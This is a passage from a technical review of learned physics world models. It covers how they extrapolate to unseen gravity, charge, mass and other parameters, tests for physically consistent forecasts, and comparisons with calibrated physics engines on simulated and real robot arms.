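| Robot arm catching a ball | 4 ± 0.5 | −1 to 10 | Success | 9.5% | 23.3% |
| Robot arm hitting a ball into a basket | 9.8 ± 2 | 0 to 20 | Success | 27.4% | 30.5% |
| Robot arm keeping a ball bouncing | 9.8 ± 2 | 0 to 20 | Success | 17.7% | 23.8% |

For the ball in flight, the new model's position error was 34% lower at the last step and 30% lower on average over the forecast. It was the most accurate model at 22 of the 25 gravity values. Its velocity forecasts were no better than DINO-WM's, and at high gravity they were worse. The gain was larger for the square than for the triangle, whose uneven collisions magnify small errors.

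Catching improved most, but the arm still missed more than three balls in four. Even at the training gravity it caught 42.3%, compared with 16.0% with DINO-WM's features. Strong gravity makes the ball bounce more often, so a small timing error puts the catcher in the wrong place. These control results also provide little evidence about forecasting, because the arm's controller never runs the predictor. The controller is a separate network trained on recorded successes, and it takes the frozen encoder's output and the gravity as input, with new images every few steps.

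The basket task shows how erratic a network can be outside its training range. At 13.9 m/s², the controller using DINO-WM's features scored 61.2% and the one using the new encoder scored 1.8%. At 16.0 m/s², the DINO-WM controller scored 0.8% and the other scored 58.6%. Both gaps persisted when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds. With swings this large, an average difference of three percentage points means little.

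### How fast the error can grow

Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on the error at an unseen gravity, using a simplified linear version of the model. A one-step forecast can be wrong because the encoder discarded something that affects the next state, or because the predictor advances the remaining information incorrectly. In free flight, gravity has a simple effect on both the true step and the forecast errors. Over a time step Δ, it changes the velocity by −gΔ and the height by −gΔ²/2, so both changes are linear in g.

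If the learned predictor is also a straight line in g, so is its error, which then consists of a constant part plus a slope times the distance from the mean training gravity ḡ. Averaged over training gravities with variance σ², the squared error is the constant squared plus σ² times the slope squared. When σ is small, a model can have a badly wrong slope and still have a small training error. The largest error at a new gravity g that is consistent with a given training error is that training error multiplied by

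√(1 + (g − ḡ)²/σ²)

When the training gravities are 4 ± 0.5 m/s² and the test gravity is 9 m/s², the error grows by a factor of √(1 + 5²/0.5²), or about 10. For example, a model that overstates differences from 4 m/s² by 20% treats 4.5 as 4.6, so its typical training error is 0.1. It treats 9 as 10, an error of 1.

A wider training band makes the factor smaller. With a training band of 9.8 ± 2, it is 5.2 at a gravity of 20. Some extrapolation tests are mild by this measure. For the granular simulator of Manoharan and colleagues, if the response were linear in the friction angle, the factor would be 1.9 at the test angle of 42.5°, compared with 1.6 at the training angle of 40°.

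The bound depends on strong assumptions. A neural predictor need not be linear in gravity, and Liu and colleagues say that supplying gravity as an input does not guarantee extrapolation. Bounces also make the ball's true height nonlinear in gravity. One second after being dropped from 3 m, a ball is at a height of 3 − g/2 for gravities up to 6 m/s², at which it just reaches the floor. Extending that line to 9 m/s² would put the ball 1.5 m below the floor. The bound also covers only a single step, and a rollout can amplify each step's error.

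Liu and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts used the supplied gravity. For squares falling at 2, 4 and 6 m/s², they gave the model gravity values from 0 to 8 m/s² in steps of 2. The rollout error was lowest when the value was correct, even at 2 and 6, which are four standard deviations from the training mean. The model had therefore learned roughly the right dependence on gravity, but steps of 2 m/s² are too coarse to detect the 20% overstatement in the example above.

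### Adding a few new gravities

Training on data from a few values outside the band turns much of the extrapolation into interpolation. Liu and colleagues continued training on 800 episodes at each of four gravities (0, 2, 6 and 8), mixed with 5,000 episodes from the original band. They then tested on 13 other gravities between these four. Errors fell by 13.6% for the square and 20.8% for the triangle. The average reduction across all models and shapes was 14.1%, compared with 6.9% when they left out the original data. Training only on the new gravities also made every model noticeably worse near 4 m/s².

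In the mixed data, the standard deviation of gravity is about 2 m/s², so the factor in the bound at 9 m/s² falls from 10 to 2.7. The measured gains are much smaller, probably because most of the error in these scenes comes from collisions and accumulated small mistakes, which training on more gravity values does little to fix.

### Whether the encoder or the predictor explains the gain

Liu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of why their model extrapolates better. In the introduction, they describe replacing either the encoder or the predictor of a trained model with a fresh one and retraining. A new encoder made no difference and a new predictor made the model worse, so they credit the predictor, but they give no figures for this test. Later they credit the encoder and support this with detailed experiments.

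They trained two models on the square, one with a recurrent predictor and one with a transformer. They then froze both encoders, discarded the predictors, and trained new predictors of both types on each encoder. The encoder originally trained with the recurrent predictor gave about 12% lower rollout error with either type of new predictor. Its error was 1.376 compared with 1.555 for a new recurrent predictor, and 1.269 compared with 1.453 for a new transformer. The advantage stayed with the encoder, which supports the later account. Nearly all of the advantage came from better velocity forecasts, and position errors were slightly higher.

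They also trained new recurrent predictors on their own encoder and on DINO-WM's, and compared one-step predictions made from real frames. Predictions using their own encoder were better at all 25 gravities, by about 32% at the values furthest from the training band. When the predictors took their own outputs as input, the gap grew several times larger, then shrank towards the end of the rollout.

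However, the predictor matters too. On what appears to be the same measure, the original pairs of encoder and predictor had errors of 0.380 and 0.458, about a third of those with new predictors. This effect is much larger than the 12% difference between encoders, and it agrees with the introduction's remark that replacing the predictor hurts. The experiments don't show that the multi-step loss produced the better encoder, which the paper's summary claims, because both encoders in the swap were trained with that loss. Each model was also trained only once.

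### Supplying the way a parameter enters

Wang and colleagues take the other route and write the parameter's role into the model. Their models have about 9,000 weights and predict the rate of change of a state z as

G(z; θ) = θ·g(z) + h(z)

where g and h contain learned functions and θ is a parameter such as charge or gravity. If g and h are correct for the states that a forecast visits, the forecast is correct for any θ. The proof is a single substitution. Wang and colleagues call such a map separable, but note that a known nonlinear formula would work equally well.

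The tests used simulations of charged particles in a ring-shaped cavity, charged particles on a two-dimensional grid, and shallow water. One control has the same design but passes the parameter through an ordinary network. Another is an unstructured network of about the same size. The errors in the table are relative to the variance of the true motion.

| Change | Measure | Separable map | Parameter through a network | Unstructured network |
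|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge +1 to −1, cavity | Training runs that reversed the orbits | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Charge +1 to −1, grid | Training runs that reversed the orbits | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Charge 1 to 2, cavity | Error | 0.096 | 4.2 | 7,700 |
| Gravity 1.0 to 1.5, water | Error | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.06 | 2,500 |

At a charge of 2, a model trained directly on that charge had an error of 0.088, so extrapolating added almost nothing to the separable model's error. Transfer to half the cavity's energy-loss rate also worked, with an error of 0.2% in the rate. In the cavity, the controls did worse than chance on the reversed charge. Every orbit in training had turned the same way, so they had learned the direction as a fixed property of the motion rather than an effect of the charge.

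With the map in place, distance from the training value hardly matters. In the cavity, errors after 1,000 steps were about the same at charges of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and adding a second training charge did not reduce them. Accuracy fell when particles reached states that training had not covered. On the grid, particles with reversed charge gradually moved into such positions and speeds, and the error in their speed rose from 4.6% after 25 steps to 36% after 200.

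The formula alone would not have been enough to predict at new values of θ, because most of these models trained at a single value. Data from one value determine only the sum θg + h, not g and h separately. For example, a puck with μ = 0.1 decelerates at 0.98 m/s², which fits both 9.8μ and 4.9μ + 0.49, but at μ = 0.3 these expressions give 2.94 and 1.96 m/s². Data from slides at a second value of μ would show which is correct. Wang and colleagues' models instead rely on the supplied equations to specify which terms the parameter multiplies. In the water model, gravity multiplies only the potential energy, which depends on the water's height.

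This is also how the models avoid the bound of Liu and colleagues, which would be infinite here because training at a single gravity gives zero variance in gravity.

### Where no map is supplied

The same reasoning predicts failures. In the cavity, each particle's charge is spread in a bell curve whose width appears inside an exponential, and the models have no input for that width. When Wang and colleagues widened the curve from 0.10 to 0.16, the error rose to 111 times its usual value. In the water model, they changed the exponent in the pressure law from 2 to 1.7 and to 2.3, and the error rose by a factor of a billion or more. On the grid, a change in particle width raised the error only sevenfold, short of the tenfold threshold they had set in advance.

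In each case they also trained a model with the correct physics built in, and it succeeded. So the earlier failures happened because the map was missing, not because the system was too hard to learn.

The paper calls these failures refusals, which is misleading because the model produces a forecast as usual. Only a comparison with the true outcome reveals that the forecast is wrong, so a user would have to know beforehand which parameters the model can handle.

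The functional form supplied to a model can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues fitted an oscillator with a model that assumes a roughly quadratic energy, then made the true energy increasingly quartic. When the true energy was purely quadratic, this model was 42 times more accurate than a generic network of the same size. At the strongest quartic setting, it was 213 times less accurate than the generic network. System identification has the same misspecification problem, though here a poor fit to the training data gives some warning.

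### How much the supplied structure does

The extrapolation itself comes largely from the supplied equations. Once the map is in place, transfer to a new gravity only requires substituting the new value. The controls could not match this because the charge they received never varied in training, so the data contained no evidence of what charge does. Their failure confirms the argument from training support, but it does not fairly measure what an unstructured network could learn from many charges.

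Larger networks did not clearly help either. Wang and colleagues trained generic models with 10,000 to 100 million weights and found none that reliably reversed the orbits. They call the study inconclusive because only one size did well enough on the original task for its failure on the new one to be informative. In an early version of the result, two sizes did well enough, but a repeat with ten runs did not reproduce this.

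Wang and colleagues say that the designer supplies the general form of the equations, the interaction kernels, the place where energy can leave the system, the external forces and the parameter's role. The model learns the energy function, the material laws, the rate of energy loss and the strength of the couplings, and the paper does not claim to discover laws without help.

Extrapolation needs accurate learned functions as well as the right map to put them into. One model trained on recordings from cavities that conserve energy and cavities that lose it at a rate of 0.5. Its training data showed only which recordings belonged together, not their rates, and it estimated the rates as 0.000012 and 0.481. In another test, on water waves, the pressure followed a curve that the model had to learn. Wang and colleagues compared this model with a version that could learn only a straight line. Both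 were given the same role for gravity, but at a new gravity the straight-line version's error was 2.4 to 17 times larger, depending on the size of the waves.

All three systems are simulations whose equations are linear in the parameters that transferred, and the models receive the full state. Both conditions are hard to meet when a model observes a real object through a camera.

### Real video and inferred parameters

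*LaWM* (2026) builds in a weaker kind of structure, the principle of least action, from which physicists derive the equations of motion. It trains on real video covering one range of a measured quantity, such as pendulum length, and is tested outside that range. When every model used the same tracked positions, *LaWM* was the most accurate on four of five tests, but the paper describes the gain as "consistent but modest". The gap widened when each system also had to find the objects in the video, mostly because the other systems' perception transferred poorly outside the training range. On pendulum length, *LaWM*'s error in this setting was 0.386, compared with 0.839 for a rival.

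A structured model can have much lower error than a baseline and still get worse when the physical parameters change. In the damped-pendulum test of *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, a baseline's acceleration error was about 10 rad/s² under all conditions. The structured model's error was far lower, but doubling the mass raised it about fourfold, and lengthening the rod raised it almost sevenfold. The larger increase for the longer rod makes sense, because doubling the mass changes only the effect of drag, while lengthening the rod also changes the effect of gravity.

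When a model has to infer the parameter, the inference must extrapolate as well. *Wiggle and Go! System Identification for Zero-Shot Dynamic Rope Manipulation* (2026) trains a network to estimate a rope's physical parameters, then tests it on values outside the training range. For true damping between 0.100 and 1.499, the network's estimates stayed between 0.016 and 0.089, near the edge of its training range. Even a perfect simulator would forecast the wrong motion from those estimates. The context vector of Luo and colleagues may be limited in the same way, although forecasts using it worsened only gradually when an arm's damping left the training range.

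A search that fits each object separately does not have this limit. A black-box search reproduced the real motion of a chain, which was unlike the ropes in training, better than the network did. The two methods were about equally accurate on the ten familiar pairs of rope and weight.

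## Testing forecasts in simulators with changed laws

The network in *Wiggle and Go!* outputs its estimate of a rope's damping, so errors in it are easy to see. Most world models output only images or positions, so researchers have to infer from the predicted motion which physics the forecast follows. They can compare the forecast with a simulation, fit a simulator's parameters to it, or calculate the forces the predicted motion would require.

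### Comparing forecasts with held-out simulations

The simplest test is to run a simulator in a new configuration and measure how far the forecast is from the result. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACWM-Phys*, ran this test on a video model in eight simulated scenes. They trained a separate copy for each scene, usually on about 2,000 episodes, and gave each copy the first frame and the actions. The table shows the errors for six of the scenes as squared pixel differences, in thousandths, with more weight on the pixels that change most during the episode.

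| Scene | What changed in the test | Error, familiar configurations | Error, new configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Number and position of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Pushing a rope | Length of 3.1 m, compared with 2.0–2.8 m in training | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Moving cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Pouring water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Two-link arm | Target positions | 5.6 | 8.9 |
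| Seven-joint arm | Wider range of movement | 13.5 | 53.8 |

The error was five times as large for a rope only 11% longer than any in training. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on patterns of appearance instead of fully learning the physics. That may be true, but none of the eight tests changes gravity or friction, and the model could also fail because it has never generated an image of an arm in that pose. The error for cubes fell in the new configurations, so the score probably also depends on how hard each scene is to generate.

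*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) avoids the drawing problem by giving models the full physical state. It compares four architectures on ten MuJoCo scenes that each isolate one kind of motion, such as free fall or a spinning top. Each model received 10 true steps and forecast the next 90. A neural ODE was the most accurate on three of the four scenes in the main comparison. For a ball circling on a string, its squared error was 0.0012, compared with 0.018 for a diffusion model, 0.82 for Dreamer's recurrent model and 0.98 for a transformer. But the neural ODE's error grew exponentially as forecasts got longer, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model using only the previous state at each step.

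Researchers can adjust the range of the data in these scenes, but the published experiments do not hold out any values of a physical parameter. They measure how well a model learns one law but do not test whether it would follow a changed one.

### Finding the object that fits the forecasts

*IMPLY* works backwards from forecasts to a mass and a friction coefficient. It uses the scene from CALIPER in which a puck strikes a box. Mehta and Baviskar first simulated 9,975 combinations of strike speed, mass and friction, and recorded how far the box slid in each. A world model then forecasts the slides of one box at five new speeds, and a search finds the mass and friction that best reproduce all five:

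(m̂, μ̂) = argmin Σ_k (f(v_k, m, μ) − log d̂_k)²

Here f is the logarithm of the simulated slide at speed v_k, and d̂_k is the forecast slide. The disagreement is the error that remains after the best fit. It is near zero when a single box could produce every forecast.

Forecasts can have a low disagreement and still not fit the box on the table. Suppose a box slides 4 cm after a 0.45 m/s strike, and slides grow with the square of the speed. A model that ignores the box and always predicts a typical slide might forecast 8 cm at 0.45 m/s and 22 cm at 0.75 m/s. A single box could produce both slides, but not the box on the table. *IMPLY* therefore adds two observed strikes to the same fit, a step it calls anchoring. No box can slide both 4 cm and 8 cm at the same speed, so the disagreement rises.

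Mehta and Baviskar tested this on 200 boxes with four artificial models whose faults they chose:

| Artificial model | Disagreement, forecasts alone | Disagreement, with two observed strikes | True error (log slide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct physics | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Slightly different physics for each forecast | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
| Typical slide for every box | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.368 |
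| Box never moves | 4.715 | 4.114 | 6.516 |

The same thing happened with V-JEPA 2-AC, fine-tuned on 1,500 episodes. With the right calibration clips, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the boxes' true slides, compared with the 0.05 reported earlier for another box's clips. The disagreement among the forecasts alone was 0.159 with the right clips and 0.153 with the wrong ones, so it could not be used to detect the swap. When the observed strikes were included, the disagreement was 0.195 with the right clips and 0.299 with the wrong ones, and it was lower with the right clips for 73% of 300 boxes.

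Even with the right clips, forecasts were typically off by about 40%. The anchored disagreement rose with this error (a correlation of 0.92), so a robot could use it to decide which forecasts to trust before seeing the outcome. However, it needs a simulator that matches the scene, and errors in that simulator would distort the score. The evidence from learned models also comes from only one architecture. Mehta and Baviskar did not score a second model, Cosmos-Predict2, because after fine-tuning it moved the box 26 mm at every strike speed, while the true slides ranged from 26 to 159 mm.

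### One physics across different actions

He and colleagues measure whether forecasts for different actions agree, and also train a model to make them agree. Their score compares two fits. In the first, each of K forecasts can have its own physical parameters. In the second, all of them must share one set:

E_ind = (1/K) Σ_k min_w ℓ_k(w)

E_shared = min_w (1/K) Σ_k ℓ_k(w)

Here ℓ_k(w) is the distance between forecast k and a simulation of the same actions with parameters w. The gap, E_shared − E_ind, is the error added by requiring all forecasts to share one w. Suppose a model forecasts that a puck will slide 0.51 m when launched at 1 m/s and 1.02 m when launched at 2 m/s. The first forecast fits μ = 0.1 and the second fits μ = 0.2, so E_ind is zero. No single μ fits both, so the gap is positive.

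To reduce the gap, He and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether several outcomes could come from the same physics. They used its score as an extra training objective for the video model from *ACWM-Phys* and to steer the model while it generated video. They tested the result on cubes, ropes and water, with hidden properties such as drag, stiffness and viscosity. The average gap fell 84.3%, from 0.0238 to 0.0037, and pixel errors also fell slightly. The evaluation uses a separate simulator and separate networks that read positions from the video, so the improvement does not come from scoring the model with its own training signal.

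Forecasts can be consistent with each other but wrong about the physics, so He and colleagues also compared the shared fit with the simulator's true settings. It matched them exactly in 85.0% of held-out groups, compared with 57.3% for the original model. Both figures are surprisingly high, because the models received only the opening frame and the actions, and the design pairs identical opening frames with different hidden settings. Guessing would rarely succeed, since there were nine possible settings for cubes and ropes and sixteen for water. Counting ties as correct may partly explain the high scores, and the scenes may also have contained unintended clues. The recovery scores are therefore weaker evidence than the gap.

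He and colleagues also tested parameter values halfway between the training values. With each parameter's training range scaled to length 1, the fitted parameters were off by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.226 for the original model. They did not test values outside the training range.

### Different machines that obey the same law

*IMPLY* and *OneWorld* change the physics behind one visible scene. Gu and Yan's FoLaSim does this with the form twins described earlier, which look the same but obey different laws, and it also has law twins, which look different but obey the same law. They use "law" for everything that determines how a mechanism responds to force, including its inertia, gravity forces and friction. For example, a planetary gear train with an off-centre weight and a belt-driven lift are law twins if their parts have masses that make both follow a pendulum's equation. FoLaSim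 solves for those masses and reports when no physically possible parts would work.

For robots, it can use a formula. A plain box can replace a rigid link if it matches the link's ten inertial numbers. If the link has mass m and principal moments of inertia I₁, I₂ and I₃, half the box's length along the first axis is

a₁ = √(3(I₂ + I₃ − I₁) / 2m)

and the other two lengths follow in the same way. For nineteen robots, the box versions reproduced the original dynamics to machine precision. Changing the law has an obvious effect by comparison. In one run, a four-legged robot with every part 1.4 times as dense walked 0.96 m while the original walked 1.71 m under the same controller.

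### Calculating the force a forecast leaves unexplained

Because Gu and Yan know the law and the motor torques, they can check a forecast without recording the true outcome. They calculate the torque that the predicted motion would require and subtract the torque that the motor applied. For the pendulum, the unexplained torque is

δ = ml²·q̈ + b·q̇ + mgl·sin q − τ

where the angle q, velocity q̇ and acceleration q̈ come from the forecast. Take a 1 kg bob on a 1 m rod at 30° on Earth, with no motor and no damping. Gravity pulls it back with 4.9 N·m. If the forecast swings at the Martian rate, its acceleration is −1.85 rad/s², which leaves 3.05 N·m unexplained, as if something invisible were holding the bob up.

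When the forecast is a video, the program first locates each moving part in every frame and checks that the parts are still connected at the joints. It then converts the positions to joint angles and fits smooth curves to nine frames at a time to estimate velocity and acceleration. Small position errors become large acceleration errors, so Gu and Yan measure how much unexplained torque such errors can cause and treat that amount as the noise floor.

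One test used a correct simulation of a two-motor mechanism, slowed to 80% of its speed. The mechanism was intact in every frame, but the motion left 5.9 and 2.9 N·m of torque unexplained at the two motors, 48 and 33 times the floor.

Position errors can fail to reveal faulty physics when a controller corrects the motion. A faulty model that used the average law for every mechanism stayed within 0.01 rad of the truth, but left 0.26 N·m of torque unexplained. In another test, Gu and Yan raised an apple, a ball and a robot's body 2 cm into the air while keeping all joint angles correct. No contact force could support them, so the unexplained force was at least 220 times the noise floor. The advantage of checking for unexplained forces shrinks with video at ten frames per second, because noise raises that floor. At that frame rate and without a tracking controller, comparing positions caught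 moderate errors more often.

### Four tests, and wrong models that pass some of them

Gu and Yan combine unexplained torque, which applies to one forecast at a time, with tests that compare several forecasts. The reuse test applies corresponding torques to two law twins and checks that their forecasts also correspond. The adjustment test changes one mechanism's law and checks that the forecast changes by the right amount. The consistency test checks whether a single law explains all the forecasts for one mechanism across starting states and torques. The anchor test checks that forecasts for a reference mechanism match its true law under known torques.

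A model that barely moves anything passes the reuse test, because two motionless forecasts agree. It also passes a check on energy, since motors do no work on a mechanism that stays still. But a pendulum can stay still at 30° only if something supplies 4.9 N·m, so the unexplained torque reveals the error. Gu and Yan construct other wrong models that pass most of the tests:

| Wrong model | Tests it can pass | Test that catches it |
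|---|---|---|
| Uses one average law for every mechanism | Reuse, consistency | Adjustment, anchor |
| Adds a false gravity force that differs between twins | Adjustment, consistency | Reuse |
| Uses the right law for some torques and a scaled one for others | Reuse, adjustment, anchor | Consistency |
| Multiplies inertia, gravity forces and friction by the same factor | Reuse, adjustment, consistency | Anchor, if motors apply known torques |

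Passing all four tests exactly is provably equivalent to being correct for every mechanism and action tested. The proof assumes that twins and law changes link every mechanism to the reference one, that the true laws belong to the family of laws under consideration, and that the anchor's torques reveal every parameter. Real forecasts always have some error, and a second theorem shows that the possible error grows with the number of links from the reference mechanism.

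### Trajectory models can use evidence from a twin

Law twins also separate the benefit of evidence with the right law from the benefit of evidence with the right appearance. Gu and Yan ask a model to forecast one mechanism at a changed density, a combination that never appeared in training. As evidence, the model gets a recording of either that mechanism or its law twin, at either the forecast's density or a different one.

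The first tests used models that receive the mechanism's coordinates and the rule for converting them to its twin's. Without evidence, the forecasts were off by 7 to 34 milliradians. With evidence from a different-looking twin that obeyed the right law, the error fell to between 2 and 5 milliradians. Evidence from the correct mechanism under the wrong law helped little. On three robots, it led to errors 4 to 11 times as large as those with same-law evidence from the box versions. The conversion rule makes the task much easier, because the model does not have to discover how the two mechanisms correspond.

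Accurate forecasts were not always consistent with a single law. A recurrent model's trajectories were off by only 0.0031 rad, but the best single law fitted to some of its forecasts left 0.38 N·m unexplained on others, compared with 0.0083 N·m for the same procedure on true simulations. Another model's forecasts fit a single incorrect law almost perfectly.

Same-law evidence from a twin also improved decisions. Gu and Yan had a planner use each model to choose among 64 constant torques, then measured how much worse the chosen torque was than the best one. The evidence reduced this loss 16-fold for the recurrent model and 170-fold for the other. Forecasts with more unexplained torque generally led to worse choices (a rank correlation of 0.74 among forecasts under the same law), so unexplained torque can help identify bad decisions before a robot acts.

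### Released video models did not adjust

Gu and Yan then tested four released video world models without any further training. None adjusted correctly when the density changed. LingBot-VA barely moved the mechanisms, so its forecasts for law twins matched each other but were both wrong. BWM also barely moved them and added robot arms to the picture. Ctrl-World drew an arm across the mechanism and never produced an intact forecast. Cosmos3-Nano moved the mechanisms too far and broke most of them apart.

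Three of the models accept a recording as history. All three improved more when the recording showed the right mechanism than when it showed a different-looking twin with the right law. Under all six laws tested, a recording of the twin helped LingBot-VA less than a still image of it did.

Gu and Yan caution that these abstract, flat mechanisms lie far outside the video models' training data. They suggest testing the models on more familiar robots and fine-tuning them on twins. The added arms and broken joints support this caution, because a model that cannot draw the mechanism will fail whether or not its physics is right. The results show that these models cannot forecast unfamiliar machines without further training, but a model might respond correctly to a heavier bottle in a familiar kitchen.

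### What training on varied laws added

To find out which training data help, Gu and Yan trained the same image-based model on four datasets. The first had no twins, the second added form twins at several densities, and the third also paired recordings of law twins. The fourth was the same as the third but left motor torques out of the evidence. Each model's score was its error with wrong-law evidence from the correct mechanism, minus its error with same-law evidence from a twin. Both errors are fractions of the error without evidence, so a positive score means that matching the law helped more than matching the appearance.

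| Training data | Score, two-joint mechanism | Score, robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| No twins | 0.011 | 0.061 |
| Form twins | 0.097 | 0.028 |
| Form twins and law twins | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Form twins and law twins, no torques in evidence | 0.085 | −0.034 |

For the two-joint mechanism, varying the density made the score positive in all five training runs, compared with two of five when density was fixed. Adding law twins did not raise the score further, but it made a twin's recording as useful as the mechanism's own. Even the right evidence reduced the error by only about 5%.

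All four arm datasets already varied the density of the links, and adding twins did not help. Including motor torques mattered more. Without them, the model favoured evidence with the right appearance in all three runs, because the arm's controller kept the motion nearly the same whatever the density. A separate arm model that forecasts joint angles still needed training on varied laws. After training on many laws, it used the evidence to adjust its forecasts, whereas the same network trained on one law ignored it.

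## Learned inference compared with calibrated simulators

Given the same recording as a learned arm model, an engineer could instead fit a physics engine to it and simulate the next few seconds. Few studies of learned models include this comparison, and Luo and colleagues also omit it.

The design of such a comparison can decide its outcome. Both methods should get the same calibration data. Some tests should use parameter values outside the network's training range, where the physics engine loses little accuracy because its equations are the same at every mass. Others should include motion that the engine's equations describe badly, because an engine makes very few errors on data from a similar engine. Computation also needs careful comparison, because an engine has to search for parameter values again for every new object, while a network does most of its computation in training.

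### A learned arm model against three physics engines

Gu and Yan came closest to such a comparison, using a simulated six-joint arm called the SO-101. Each configuration of the arm had its own link densities, payload and motor properties, such as gains, supply voltage and delay. For each test configuration, every method received the same 18 s of commands and measured joint angles, but no torques. It then forecast 3 s of new motion from the commands for that motion and its first four angle readings.

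The learned model is a recurrent network with about 243,000 weights, trained on 96 configurations. It compresses the 18 s into a context vector, then uses that vector and the future commands to predict how far each joint will be from its commanded angle.

The three engines, Newton, Genesis and Isaac Sim, started from a standard description of the arm. For each configuration, a black-box search adjusted 23 parameters, including gains, friction, delay and one scale factor for all the masses. It tried 24 candidates in each of 160 rounds. Gu and Yan also adapted the method of Kovalev and colleagues, which fits only three parameters per joint.

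| Method | Error, inside training range | Error, heavier payloads | Error, only masses vary | Mean error | Time for 32 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.063° | 0.085° | 0.042° | 0.059° | 1.4 ms |
| Newton, calibrated | 0.031° | 0.039° | 0.029° | 0.032° | 2.7 s |
| Genesis, calibrated | 0.029° | 0.038° | 0.029° | 0.031° | 5.8 s |
| Isaac Sim, calibrated | 0.029° | 0.038° | 0.029° | 0.031° | 16.2 s |
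| Three numbers per joint | 0.136° | 0.132° | 0.089° | 0.116° | 0.64 s |

The engines' errors were about half the learned model's, but all the errors were small. On a 30 cm arm, the learned model's mean error would move the tip by 0.3 mm. The simulated sensors round each angle to the nearest 0.088°, which alone produces a typical error of 0.025°, so the engines were probably close to the best possible score.

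Payloads of 170 to 190 g, above the training maximum of 150 g, raised the learned model's error by 34%, slightly more than the 26% to 29% increase in the engines' errors. The test was mild, though, since the heaviest payload was only 27% above that maximum.

The engines had a large advantage here because the data came from Gu and Yan's own simulator, which uses the same rigid-body equations and motor formula as the engines. The clearest mismatch was that one scale factor had to represent link densities and payloads that varied separately.

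The method with three numbers per joint had twice the mean error of the learned model, in part because its motor formula leaves out delay, friction and supply voltage. Some of the gap may also come from the fitting procedure, which compared only three observations at a time and stopped after 3,000 updates in every case.

### What the speed figures include

The engines needed 3,600 time steps to simulate 3 s, while the network needed 90. A robot that replans ten times a second could compare 32 options between decisions with the network, but not with any of the engines as Gu and Yan ran them. Speed also depends on the engine software. MuJoCo's GPU version, which ran the method with three numbers per joint, completed the same 3,600 steps in 0.64 s.

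These timings leave out fitting and training. If every candidate in the search replays the full 18 s, fitting an engine to one configuration takes 3,840 replays, or about 19 hours of simulated motion. The network's whole training set contains 4.8 hours of motion. Engines can run many replays in parallel, so the fit takes much less than 19 hours of real time. But each arm in a fleet would need its own fit, and another whenever its load changed, while the network needs only another 18 s of motion in each case.

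### Calibration data from the wrong arm

Gu and Yan also gave the learned model calibration data from a different configuration, or none at all. They repeated this with two networks of the same design trained on less varied arms. The last column shows how much the forecast changes from one configuration to the next, as a share of the true change.

| Training data | Error, own calibration data | Error, another arm's data | Error, no calibration data | Share of true change |
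|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses and motors vary | 0.063° | 0.477° | 0.273° | 0.90 |
| Only masses vary | 0.334° | 0.378° | 0.355° | 0.18 |
| One configuration | 0.355° | 0.355° | 0.355° | 0.00 |

The fully trained model did worse with the wrong calibration data than with none. The network trained on a single configuration did not use the calibration recording, because all its training recordings came from the same arm.

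When only the masses varied between test arms, the fully trained model's forecasts changed 64% as much as they should have. This fits the earlier result that a tight controller hides the load's effect on the joint angles. The engines did better with the same angles, probably because their equations already specified how mass affects motion.

### The frozen model on a real arm

Gu and Yan then ran the network on a real arm of the same design, with frozen weights and no calibration data. They did not run the engines on the real arm, so this test shows only how well the network transfers to hardware.

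In 24 runs of small movements, within about 3° of the starting position, the network's error was 0.70°, compared with 0.67° for a forecast that the arm would not move. In nine larger reaches of 8° to 10°, the network's error was 0.23°, compared with 3.06° for the forecast of no movement and 1.05° for a forecast that the joints would follow their commands exactly.

Varied training also reduced errors on the real arm. Averaged over three training runs, the network trained on one configuration had errors of 1.08° on the small movements and 0.72° on the reaches. Full variation reduced these to 0.71° and 0.24°. Varying only the masses changed almost nothing, so the gain came from the varied motors.

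The forecasts were also used to choose a duration of 1.0, 1.4 or 1.8 s for each of three reaches. The choice was 1.0 s each time, which had the lowest measured cost, 23% below that of 1.8 s. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because always picking the shortest duration would have done equally well.

Estimating the payload explicitly was also harder on real hardware. Gu and Yan converted the motors' reported loads into a mass, using the arm's own weight as a reference. For the 47 g wrench, they got 44 g from the shoulder, 23 g from the elbow and 19 g from the wrist. They had not measured the fixture or the position of the wrench's centre of mass, so they do not present these figures as an identification of the payload.

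### Fitting an engine from video

Gu and Yan's network was trained on 96 arms before it was used on a new one. A world model trained from scratch on a single scene is in a much weaker position. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this in *PIN-WM* when they compared such a model with a physics engine fitted directly from video.

Their robot first moves a camera around an object, and the program represents the surface as many small coloured discs, which it can then draw in any pose. The robot next pushes the object once in a straight line while a second camera records. A differentiable engine g predicts the object's pose after each step, a renderer I draws it, and an optimiser adjusts the physical parameters θ to minimise

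Σ_t ‖I(g(x_t, a_t, θ)) − I_{t+1}‖²

where x_t is the simulated state, a_t is the pusher's movement and I_{t+1} is the recorded frame. The gradient passes back through the renderer and the engine to the mass, inertia, friction and bounciness. The program therefore never has to estimate positions from the video as a separate step, though it does need the object's shape.

Li and colleagues then trained a controller inside the fitted engine, varying each parameter at random by up to 10%. In simulated tests, the controller had to push a flat object to a target pose or flip an object over by poking it. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

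| Model used to train the controller | Recordings from the scene | Success, push | Success, flip | Position error after one push | Position error after one flip action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, second generation | 100 | 1% | 0% | 7.6 cm | 23 cm |
| Engine fitted by black-box search | 1 | 58% | 11% | 3.0 cm | 14 cm |
| PIN-WM | 1 | 97% | 83% | 1.7 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Engine with true parameters | None | 98% | 89% | – | – |

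Dreamer quickly fitted its training recordings but failed on new pushes, even with 100 times as much data. PIN-WM did almost as well as an engine with the true parameters. The comparison puts learned models in general at a disadvantage, because this Dreamer had not been trained on other objects and so could not learn from them how friction affects motion. The simulated target also obeyed rigid-body physics, so PIN-WM's fitted engine had roughly the right equations.

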